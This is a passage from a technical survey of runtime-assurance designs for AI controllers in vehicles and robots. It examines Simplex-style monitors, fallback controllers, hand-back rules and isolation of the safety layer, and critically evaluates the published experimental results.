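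Damare and colleagues also searched 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would make the network take an unsafe action, and found five. The network broke the voltage limit in all five cases when it ran alone, and in none with Bb-Simplex. Five cases are few, but the guarantee rests on a proof, which assumes that the model's equations describe the microgrid exactly. They leave noise and other uncertainty for future work, and they considered only runs in which the battery did not change between charging and discharging.

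### Checking the plan instead of the fallback

Every method so far needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to build one for nonlinear machines. Their Black-Box Simplex drops the requirement and checks each fallback plan when it might be needed.

At every step, the AI proposes one command. An unverified planning program builds a sequence that starts with this command and continues with an escape. The decision module tests the whole sequence against a model of the machine. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command, the one the AI proposed. If the sequence is unsafe, or the test doesn't finish in time, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

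The test has to establish safety for all future time, so each sequence must end in a state that will remain safe. A car, for example, can stop at the side of the road. For robots moving in two dimensions, Mehmood and colleagues required final paths that never cross. For aircraft, they required the wings to be nearly level and the distance between every pair to have been growing for several seconds.

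Mehmood and colleagues prove a safety theorem: if the module starts with a safe sequence and never accepts an unsafe one, it always holds a safe sequence, whatever the AI and the planner produce. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second result about usefulness. The AI stays in control throughout if its commands always leave an escape, the planner always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

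In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The module rejected the AI's proposal ten times, and every robot arrived. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

In the other case, F-16 fighters flew at each other across a circle. Their collision-avoidance program consisted of neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft.

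| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the four-aircraft case, both designs were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on a wide detour, while Black-Box Simplex changed their direct courses only as much as the limit required. With 15 aircraft, the flights formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

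These results depend heavily on the model. The fighters flew in the same kind of simulation that the module used for its checks, so the predictions contained no error, and a gust of wind would erase a margin of half a foot. The limit is generous, though, since a near mid-air collision means a horizontal separation below 500 feet. Speed is also a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a laptop simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision interval. The fighters needed nearly two minutes to cross the circle. A late check isn't dangerous in this design, but it keeps the aircraft on their last stored plan, which at the start of the test was to circle indefinitely.

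### Keeping a way out when the camera fails

Simplex normally assumes that the fallback controller has the machine's position. If the AI component is the perception system, its failure removes that information. A drone that loses its vision over a busy road can no longer look for a place to land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) has the drone plan its escape while its vision still works.

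Fallback-Safe MPC builds on model predictive control, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Each time, it makes one plan to pursue the mission and another to reach a recovery set, which is a set of states in which the machine can remain safely without the failed perception. For a drone, this could mean being on the ground away from the road. The escape plan may use only sensors that will still work. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the drone has already taken the first step of its escape and can continue with the rest.

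This requirement changes normal flight. In one simulation, the drone had to cross a road with safe ground on either side. It first stayed where it could still land on the near side, then slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a route to the far side that it could complete without vision. A comparison program looked for an escape only after its vision had failed and came down on the road. In a second simulation, the drone lost its vision while landing. Fallback-Safe MPC abandoned the landing and flew away, but a planner that assumed reliable vision crashed. Both simulations gave Fallback-Safe MPC a perfect monitor, so they tested only its planning.

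The guarantee requires the alarm to come no later than the first perception error that exceeds a set bound. Designers have to choose this bound. A wider bound makes normal operation more cautious, because the planner must allow for larger errors, while a narrower one triggers the fallback more often.

Real monitors miss some failures, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate theirs on recorded failures. With n recorded failures and a chosen risk δ, the probability that the monitor misses a failure is at most δ + 1/(n + 1). To guarantee a probability of at most 5%, engineers need at least 20 recorded failures, unless the monitor simply raises an alarm every time. The bound holds only if the conditions in service match those in the recordings. Otherwise the risk rises by an amount that nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions.

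The monitor and planner were tested together on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and its 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings. The tests added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, with a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback was triggered, the aircraft would have left the runway without it.

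In the remaining runs, the stop was unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues still report a false-alarm rate near zero, because they count an alarm as false only if the perception error never exceeded the bound. An error can exceed the bound without causing harm. Comparing false-alarm rates between designs therefore requires checking how a false alarm was defined for each.

### Choosing among several certified fallbacks

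A single boundary has to cover the worst conditions the machine may meet. The braking car needs 43.5 metres in the rain and 24.75 metres in the dry. If its decision module can't distinguish wet conditions from dry, it must always switch at 43.5 metres.

Jäger and colleagues let the boundary depend on conditions. Their small delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a pavement. Its fallbacks are two versions of a standard path-following program with different settings. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so at the design stage they divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a separate recoverable region for each. In operation, the module identifies the ranges that occur on the path ahead and requires the robot to be inside all of their regions. A single region that covered every possible bend would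 have to lie inside all the computed regions, and so would be smaller.

Several fallbacks enlarge the permitted area further. The module accepts the AI's action if at least one fallback could recover from the resulting state. It checks the fallback with the quickest recovery first and records which one passed. When none passes, it switches to the one it recorded last. During the recovery it may change to a quicker fallback, but never to a slower one, so the number of changes is limited.

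The heavy computing happens at the design stage. On the robot, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. Jäger and colleagues report that the arrangement kept the robot safe when they injected faults and protected a physical robot driven by a network trained by imitation.

The weak point is that the module depends on accurate information about the conditions. It needs the curvature of the path for as long as a recovery might take, which it estimates by fitting circles to the planned route. That is reasonable for a delivery robot with a map, but a car that misclassified a wet road as dry would switch 18.75 metres too late.

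### Why control flips back and forth

Phan and colleagues report that in the original Simplex design, the AI component stayed disabled after a switch until a person re-enabled it. Sinha and colleagues' aircraft also stays stopped for the rest of the run. This is acceptable if alarms are rare and someone is nearby, but for a rover that has to reach a target, one alarm ends the mission.

Returning control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds causes rapid switching. Take the car at 15 metres per second, 24.75 metres from the lorry, and suppose its brakes happen to respond at once. After a tenth of a second it has slowed to 14.4 metres per second, at which the switching distance is 23.04 metres. The lorry is 23.28 metres away, 24 centimetres more than the switching distance, so the AI regains control. If the AI holds its speed, the car is 21.84 metres away at the next check and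 the module has to brake again, two tenths of a second after it first braked. Jäger and colleagues describe similar chatter in systems that correct an AI's output near a safety limit, where it makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery.

Engineers usually solve this with two thresholds, known as hysteresis. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can stop from that speed in 0.2 metres. It must stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, plus another centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the module therefore switches if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, so the AI keeps control for at least a few steps.

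A wider gap reduces switching further, but it can also make switching back impossible. For the rover, a gap of 20 steps would require 2.01 metres of clear space, which its sensors could never confirm because their range is 2 metres.

The fallback must also be able to reach the second threshold. A rover that braked and then waited would stay within 0.81 metres of the obstacle forever. Phan and colleagues' fallback stops the rover, turns it in a randomly chosen safe direction and drives it until it has enough room.

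Distance is only a rough guide to whether the AI will cause another alarm. For a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes, Phan and colleagues instead used a model to simulate the AI's next ten steps, and returned control if it would not trigger the switch again. Because this test uses the AI's actual behaviour, it can return control earlier when the AI would act sensibly, but it needs a good model of the patient.

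Damare and colleagues use the barrier certificate for the same purpose. Their module returns control when h, at its present rate of change, would stay positive for m more steps. The fallback held control for an average of 8 steps when m was 2 and 18 steps (about 58 milliseconds) when m was 4. Jäger and colleagues also use a second, stricter boundary, which is a smaller version of the region where they have proved their fallback is stable.

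### Retraining the AI before it returns

None of these rules changes the AI, so it may make the same mistake after it regains control if the situation recurs. Neural Simplex retrains the AI, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. At each step, the network proposes an action that the machine does not carry out. A model predicts the state the action would have led to, and the network receives a large penalty if that state lies outside the recoverable region.

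In the rover simulations, the module switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs. The fallback drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one round of retraining per step. Phan and colleagues then tested the old and retrained networks, each on its own, from the same 1,000 starting points.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an action that would trigger the switch | 100 | 8 |
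| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Retraining for these 71,000 steps helped more than extending the original training by 3 million steps, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations that had caused trouble. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the course.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the pancreas network, which led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Its fallback only switches off the insulin pump, because nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received.

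The network's behavior depends on which actions it learns from. In a separate test with a simulated balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training. One replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The other trained it on the unrecoverable action, with a penalty. Networks trained the first way proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, and networks trained the second way did so in none. A network that never learns the consequences of its mistakes may come to depend on having them corrected.

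Damare and colleagues trained on the fallback's actions and saw an improvement, but only when the fallback held control for long enough. The retrained network still failed under some of the five disturbances with m set to 2, but it withstood all five with m set to 3 or 4.

### Planning the hand-back

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna et al., 2023) describes a car that makes the two switching decisions differently. Switching to the fallback is urgent, so the car uses a quick estimate. A network trained on simulated drives predicts the average speed and the chance of collision under each driving program, and the car chooses the program with the better weighted score. Returning control can wait because the fallback is driving, so the car first simulates many possible futures, with changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults over the next three stretches of road.

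The score for a hand-back also includes a penalty that grows with the number of switches already made. Luo and colleagues don't apply this penalty to switches to the fallback, since a car should never delay braking because it has braked often. They also forbid hand-backs at junctions and roundabouts and during lane changes.

They tested five arrangements on four tracks in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 30 runs each. The table gives the median travel time in seconds, with the number of unfinished runs in brackets.

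| Arrangement | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | none finished (30) | 92 (1) | 291 (1) | 85 (0) |
| Fallback alone | 253 (0) | none finished (30) | 607 (0) | 186 (0) |
| Simplex without hand-back | 251 (0) | none finished (30) | 565 (1) | 146 (0) |
| Hand-back on a quick estimate | 129 (2) | 108 (0) | 427 (1) | 117 (0) |
| Planned hand-back | 152 (1) | 111 (0) | 362 (0) | 106 (0) |

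Hand-back saved a lot of time. On track 3, the car with planned hand-back finished in about two-thirds of the time it needed without hand-back. Planning also reduced the number of hand-backs on every track, for example from 4.5 to 2.4 per run on track 1.

A fallback controller can itself fail. On Track 2, the supposedly safe driver never finished a run, and Simplex without hand-back, which stays with that driver after switching, failed all 30 of its runs. That is hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' claim that it is the safest of the three switching designs. Both designs with hand-back completed every run on that track because they could switch away from the failing fallback.

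In normal conditions, the quick estimate did almost as well as planning. But when the researchers permanently covered the central camera partway through a run, the car that handed back on a quick estimate failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, and the car that planned its hand-backs failed to finish 6, all on track 2. The simulations used roads that also supplied the training data for the estimates, but the gap is too large to be chance.

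Phan and colleagues and Damare and colleagues all maintain that the hand-back rule can't affect safety, which is true in their designs because a proven check at the next step will catch anything unsafe the AI proposes. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the switch to the fallback relied on a learned estimate, and a car that returns control to a driver whose camera is covered can crash before the estimate reflects the danger. Without a proven switching rule, the decision to return control affects safety and needs as much evidence as the decision to take it away.

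## What can the system fall back to?

A fallback can itself fail, as the safe driver did in Luo and colleagues' simulations. Each of the six common kinds depends on something that must still work after the AI component has failed.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler algorithm | A working source of information about the surroundings | It repeats the AI's error if both use the same faulty perception |
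| The last accepted output | A recent output that is still suitable | The surroundings change and the output goes out of date |
| A fixed conservative value | One value that is safe in every situation | No such value exists, as with steering on a winding road |
| A second sensor or model | Causes of failure that differ from the first one's | Both fail on the same unfamiliar object |
| A human | Attention, and time to understand the situation | The person takes over too late |
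| A stop | Room to stop, and a place where standing still is safe | Other vehicles hit the stationary car |

### Fallbacks that share the AI's perception

Suppose a car's networks miss a lorry, and the fallback is a conventional braking program that works from the networks' list of objects. The lorry is not on the list, so the program calculates that the road is clear and does not brake. Engineers may have proved the program correct, but the proof holds only if the list is complete. The lidar layer in Bansal and colleagues' car avoids this problem because it takes its own measurements.

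A second sensor or model helps only with some causes of failure. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a backup sensor can replace a broken camera, and that software can remove haze from a foggy image. Neither helps if the image is clear but shows an overturned lorry, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when all the training images came from summer. The network would misinterpret a clear image from a second camera too.

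The same survey suggests two ways to recover part of the information. The system can point a high-resolution sensor at the doubtful area, even if that sensor is too slow or uses too much power to run all the time. It can also give a less specific answer. For example, a network that can't distinguish a car from a truck could output "vehicle", which is enough if the system would respond to both the same way.

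### Repeating an output or using a fixed one

Repeating the last accepted output requires no perception, but it works only briefly. A car at 15 metres per second that repeats a steering command for half a second travels 7.5 metres. A stored path is better than a single command because it already follows the next bend, but it can't account for a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the AI planned it.

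A fixed fallback value suits machines where errors in one direction are clearly worse, such as Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas, which switches off the insulin pump. No fixed steering angle is always safe. Keeping the wheels straight is safe on a straight road, but on a bend with a 50-metre radius it takes the car a metre off its line within 10 metres.

### Handing over to a human

A human doesn't depend on the AI's perception and can make sense of scenes that no monitor covers, but takes longer to respond. Suppose a driver needs 3 seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake, instead of the 0.3 seconds in the earlier braking example. At 15 metres per second, the car would have to raise the alarm 65 metres from the obstacle instead of 25. At 30 metres per second, the distance rises from 87 metres to 168. If the monitor can guarantee detection only within 40 metres, the driver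 will get the alarm too late at either speed.

Handing control to a person is more reasonable when the problem develops slowly, such as dirt building up on a camera. Even then, the car needs another fallback to drive it until the person is ready.

### Stopping

Stopping requires little knowledge of the surroundings, which helps explain why it is a common default, but it relies on the surrounding traffic to avoid a collision. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second, and another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide about four seconds after the first began to brake, with the second moving 9 metres per second faster than the first.

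A car that stops in a fast lane can be hit while it slows, and it remains an obstacle once it has stopped. Pulling over first avoids this, but the car must find a clear path to the roadside. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that tried to pull over after a collision dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

### When the safe output is not to brake

The best fallback also depends on which error is worse. Most of the cars described so far brake when in doubt, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one that does not. SMIRK, which exists only in a simulator, is an emergency-braking system that helps a human driver avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads. When it brakes, it uses full power.

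SMIRK's hazard analysis compared two errors. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the outcome may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something else ("ghost braking"), the outcome can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. SMIRK therefore includes a check that cancels the braking when the camera image does not resemble the training data.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the supposed pedestrian to about 3% of its size and reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned to do this on the training images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly. If the average squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection. A set of simple rules then removes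 implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the system's confidence is still high enough after these checks.

The autoencoder checks only objects at least 10 metres away. It was unreliable at closer range, probably because few training images showed people that near. SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after it rejects an object, no later image can change the decision. Borg and colleagues justify this by the restricted setting, in which only one object ever appears. On a real road the rule would be dangerous, because a single bad image could stop the system from braking for a pedestrian for the rest of the approach.

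The table shows what the check did to the results on 158,066 test images at distances of up to 80 metres.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The check reduced false detections from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, below the permitted 0.1%, but it also increased the number of missed pedestrians 14-fold. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where the miss rate rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. SMIRK still passed because the requirement allowed a miss rate of up to 7%.

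Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved one of the three figures in these test images, a male construction worker. The other figures were a woman in business clothes and a child. The training images showed only people in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected the construction worker because of what he was wearing. In an earlier test with two figures in casual and business clothes, the check added only 20 misses. An unfamiliar appearance is weak evidence that a detection is wrong, and a car on a country road is quite likely to meet a road worker.

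Another requirement limits how often SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in at least two of five consecutive images. With the check, this rate rose from 0.13% to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass against a limit of 3%, but they first state the limit as 1%.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, and in one the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit the person. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with a non-pedestrian object. Those objects were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so the result is little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to deer or rubbish bins.

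The argument for not braking relies on the driver to make up for a missed detection. But emergency braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian, which is when the driver is least able to do that. In a driverless car nobody could, so slowing down would probably be a better response to a doubtful detection than doing nothing.

### Choosing the nearest acceptable path

SMIRK's fallback leaves the driving to someone else, but a driverless car needs a fallback that can drive. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe a fallback they built at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, and tested on public roads. Their AI component is a neural network that learned to plan from 300 hours of human driving. It receives a list of nearby road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and outputs a trajectory, which gives the car's intended position, speed and steering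 for the next few seconds.

A rule-based layer then checks the trajectory in three ways:

- **Feasibility:** acceleration, curvature and the rates at which they change must stay within bounds that the engineers measured on a real vehicle. In practice they usually set tighter limits on some of these for comfort.
- **Legality:** the car must not run a red light or a stop sign, violate another vehicle's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
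- **Collision:** the car's planned positions must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and it must keep a minimum distance and time gap.

If the trajectory passes every check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the layer generates simple alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer applies the same checks to each alternative, discards those that fail and chooses the one closest to the network's trajectory. It measures closeness by ‖τ̄ − τⁱ‖₂, the straight-line distance between the network's trajectory τ̄ and an alternative τⁱ, each written as a list of numbers.

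Suppose the network proposes to be 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds, but slower traffic makes anything beyond 25 metres unsafe. An alternative that follows the traffic reaches 9, 17 and 24 metres. Its distance from the proposal is √(1² + 3² + 6²), or about 6.8. An emergency stop reaches 7, 8.3 and 8.3 metres, at a distance of about 25. Both alternatives are acceptable, so the car follows the traffic because that is closer to the proposal.

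This rule avoids unnecessary emergency stops. However, it favours the alternative most like the proposal that has just failed, whether or not it is the safest. When the network is badly wrong, that alternative may be close to the edge of what the checks allow.

Vitelli and colleagues replayed recorded city scenes in a simulator, where other road users could brake to avoid the car but not change their paths. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

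| | Network alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, and uncomfortable braking fell almost as much, so a fallback doesn't have to be rougher than the AI. But passiveness (driving well below the human driver's speed and falling behind the human's position) rose by 29.5%. The car still had a collision every 217 miles, which is far too many without a safety driver, although the count includes coming within 5 centimetres of anything, even the edge of the road.

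The layer also kept collisions low even when the network had learned from less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues examined the rejected trajectories and found that the network often cut corners too closely. It also treated large vehicles as ordinary-sized ones, which would have led it to hit a bus.

The car then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars, and it used the fallback for about 7.9% of the driving time. At that rate, the fallback is part of ordinary driving, so its quality matters as much as the network's. The distance is too short to confirm the reduction in collisions. At the simulated rates, 150 miles would produce about 14 collisions without the layer and 0.7 with it, but safety drivers would have prevented some of them.

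A small share of the network's failures got past the layer, which didn't limit how close the car could drive to the edge of its lane or fully allow for errors in predicting other vehicles. In one simulated failure, the network's last acceptable trajectory had taken the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each step had passed the checks, but the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance to the side. Simplex designs prevent this by keeping the machine in states from which the fallback can recover.

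The network and the checks use the same perception system, so if it misses a lorry, both do. The tests also could not reveal this more basic weakness, because the simulations replayed recorded perception output. An undetected lorry would not appear in the simulation, so the car could have driven through it without the simulator recording a collision.

Companies still use this general arrangement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the trajectories the company's generative model produces. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end AI system is risky because even the best models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since some of its newer rivals rely on such systems.

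NVIDIA describes the driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system with a conventional safety system running in parallel. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's full driving software also includes a "policy and safety evaluator", presumably the part that chooses between the two systems. These descriptions show that the design is in commercial use, but not how well it works.

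### Putting fallbacks in order

SafetyNet's formula does not cover the case where every alternative fails the checks. One remedy is to arrange several fallbacks in order and end with one that is always available. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) does this with arbitration graphs, a method that began in robot football.

An arbitration graph divides a machine's behaviour into components such as "follow the lane" or "change lane to the left". Each component can produce a command and has a condition that determines when it applies. An arbitrator lists the components that apply and sorts them, for example by priority or cost. In the original version, it used the best one. Spieker and colleagues added a verifier, so the arbitrator now checks the components' commands in order and uses the first that passes. The arbitrator is the safe-output controller, and any component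 further down the list can serve as a fallback.

Designers can then lengthen the list. They can add a second copy of a component, which is useful only if the component involves some randomness and might find a safe command on another attempt. They can add a component that does the same job by a different method, such as a conventional planner behind a learned one. Below these come the emergency layers. In the car, there are three:

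1. *ContinueLastManeuver* carries on with the last planned trajectory. It covers brief faults, such as a planner that produces nothing usable for a single step.
2. *FailSafe* takes over if that trajectory is no longer suitable. It follows an escape trajectory that the car planned in advance.
3. *EmergencyStop* brings the car to a halt if the assumptions behind the escape trajectory no longer hold.

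*FailSafe* requires every component to produce an escape trajectory along with its normal one. The verifier checks that the normal trajectory is physically possible and obeys the traffic rules. It also calculates everywhere other vehicles could reach under worst-case assumptions, and rejects the command if the escape trajectory overlaps any of those places. The verifier can therefore reject a lane change that looks safe in itself if the car would have no safe way out of it.

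The emergency stop is the only layer that doesn't have to pass the verifier, because otherwise the verifier could reject everything on the list and leave the car without a command. Spieker and colleagues therefore require the stop to be simple, predictable and able to work without any knowledge of the surroundings. This keeps it available when everything else has failed, but the car will stop in the same way on a motorway as in a car park, so the layers above it have to make its use rare.

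Spieker and colleagues first illustrate the method with the game Pac-Man. A bug prevents the component that should eat the nearest dot from producing a valid command. The arbitrator then tries a random move, but the verifier rejects it because it leads into a wall. Pac-Man then stays where he is, which needs no approval. Spieker and colleagues call this a safe state, but it is safe only while the ghosts are far away. If one approached, Pac-Man would have to move.

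The car experiments used a driving simulator with hand-made scenarios based on a test track in Karlsruhe. In one experiment, the lane-change component was deliberately set to underestimate the gap it needed while another vehicle was approaching fast in the next lane. Without the verifier, the car began to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds. When the verifier was used, it found that the escape trajectory overlapped the area the other vehicle might reach, so the arbitrator selected lane following instead. The car slowed down and waited until the other vehicle had passed.

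The car avoided the collision without using any of the three emergency layers, because a safe ordinary manoeuvre was available. In another experiment, the researchers made broken trajectories very likely, and the verifiers and fallback layers still produced stable commands. Spieker and colleagues claim "significant reductions in accident risk". The staged lane change shows that the mechanism works when the verifier's worst-case assumptions are correct, but one test isn't enough to measure how much the risk falls in traffic. Those assumptions could also lead the verifier to reject lane changes that a human driver would make safely in dense traffic, because the area that another vehicle might reach grows with every second of prediction.

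## What protects the safe-output controller itself?

Every command to the machine passes through the safe-output controller, so a single fault there can make the monitor and every fallback useless. For example, if the controller is stuck on the AI's output, a car will carry out a proposal that the monitor has rejected.

A stuck layer is hard to notice because the car drives normally until the AI makes a mistake. Suppose the monitor and fallback together would prevent 99% of the AI's dangerous failures, but the layer is stuck 5% of the time. The system then prevents only 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% of them, and the share that gets through rises from 1% to about 6%. Infrequent testing can leave the layer stuck that often. If it sticks about once in 10,000 hours of driving and engineers test it every 1,000 hours, each fault lasts 500 hours on average before anyone finds it. Testing every 10 hours would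 cut the 5% to 0.05%.

### What the layer needs

The safe-output controller must be small enough for engineers to verify, because nothing else checks its decisions. Engineers must also protect it from other software on the same computer, which could otherwise change it while it runs. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, De Niz (2020) warns that a bug or a cyber-attack can corrupt an "enforcer", his name for a part that intercepts and replaces unsafe actions. For instance, a faulty program might write outside its own memory and change the enforcer's speed limit from 20 to 200. Memory protection blocks such writes. De Niz calls a component trusted only if engineers have both verified and protected it.

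An isolated layer can still make bad decisions if its data are wrong. Suppose the monitor gets the car's speed from the AI component, which reports 10 metres per second when the true speed is 20. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the monitor will calculate a braking distance of 8 metres instead of 33. The monitor therefore needs measurements that the AI cannot alter. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard written mainly for drones, requires an "input manager" to check data before the monitor or fallback uses them. The input manager can discard impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and it tests whether separate measurements are consistent.

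The layer must also act on time. De Niz points out that memory protection can guarantee a correct command but not its timing. If other software delays the enforcer past its deadline, the drone can crash with the right command still waiting. His design puts a second, very simple enforcer in a protected part of the computer, with a timer that the untrusted software cannot touch. If no command has arrived by a set moment, this enforcer sends a safe one. The ordinary software must finish within D − R, where D is the deadline and R is the longest time the second enforcer may need. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds and an R of 10, the ordinary software has 90. (The default for a missing verdict is a separate choice, which the cost rule can settle.)

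Designers also have to choose what happens when the layer itself fails. They often use a watchdog, a simple timer that triggers the fallback if the layer stops sending a regular signal. In an emergency-braking system like SMIRK, the fallback would probably be not to brake, since the driver is still in control.

A watchdog detects when the controller stops responding, but not when it makes a wrong decision. Comparing the results of two copies of the controller can catch many wrong decisions, but a disagreement doesn't show which copy is wrong, so the machine has to go to a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it may need a third copy to outvote the faulty one. Identical copies have the same bugs, which is why Elektra's two channels had different designs.

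### Matching each verdict to its output

Suppose the AI proposes a speed of 20 metres per second and the monitor accepts it. Before the safe-output controller reads the proposal, the AI replaces it with 30. The car then drives at 30, although the monitor approved only 20. This can happen without an attacker, because the AI produces a new proposal in every cycle.

To prevent this, the safe-output controller can copy each proposal into memory that the AI cannot change. The monitor judges that copy, and the safe-output controller sends the same copy to the motors. If the monitor runs on another computer, its verdict has to identify the proposal. A serial number can sort out delayed messages, as the labels did in Ramakrishna and colleagues' car. But someone could change the contents without changing the number, so a safer verdict includes a fingerprint calculated from the contents. Approvals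 also need an expiry time because even an unaltered command soon goes out of date.

### Two separate systems on one chip

The strongest way to isolate the safe-output controller from the AI component is to give it its own computer, but a small robot may not have the space or power for two. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, describe a design from the Sant'Anna school in Pisa that puts both on one chip. The design uses a hypervisor called CLARE, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines and controls which processors, memory and devices each may use. CLARE runs directly on the hardware and is designed to keep delays within known limits.

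One virtual machine, the "rich domain", runs the neural network under Linux. Nesti and colleagues treat everything in it as untrustworthy, because AI software depends on large amounts of outside code and its response times vary widely. The other, the "safe domain", contains the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and it operates the motors and the sensors that the monitor uses. The two domains exchange data only through fixed channels. They still share the chip's cache and its connection to main memory, so a busy neural network could slow the safety software. To limit this, CLARE reserves part of the cache and part of the memory connection's capacity for each domain.

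The first experiment used a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The network had only 769 parameters and had learned in simulation. It ran on three processor cores, while the safe domain ran on a fourth under a small real-time operating system. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain measured the angles, sent them to the network and read the network's proposed command.

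The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and applied two tests:

- **Stability:** it calculated xᵀPx, where x lists the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that the engineers worked out in advance. If the result is below 1, the fallback can still bring the rod back upright.
- **Freshness:** it checked that the network's latest message was new, since an old message meant that Linux had missed a deadline.

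The switch selected the fallback when the monitor detected a problem. It returned control to the network only after xᵀPx fell below 0.1, which left a wide enough gap between the takeover and hand-back conditions to prevent rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network made it less stable. The fallback then took over and steadied the rod, and the network resumed control.

In 10,000 measurements, the stability calculation never took more than 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic never took more than 3.1 microseconds. The full loop through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. As Nesti and colleagues note, even the slowest loop met the 4-millisecond deadline, though by only 24 microseconds. A longer run could well include a loop that misses the deadline, but the freshness test is meant for that case, and the fallback does not need Linux.

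The stability test checks only the rod's present state and does not predict the effect of the network's next command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require this prediction. They left it out because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they report that the problem never occurred. They also tested the edge of that region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed, though they note that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

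### The rover and the simulated attack

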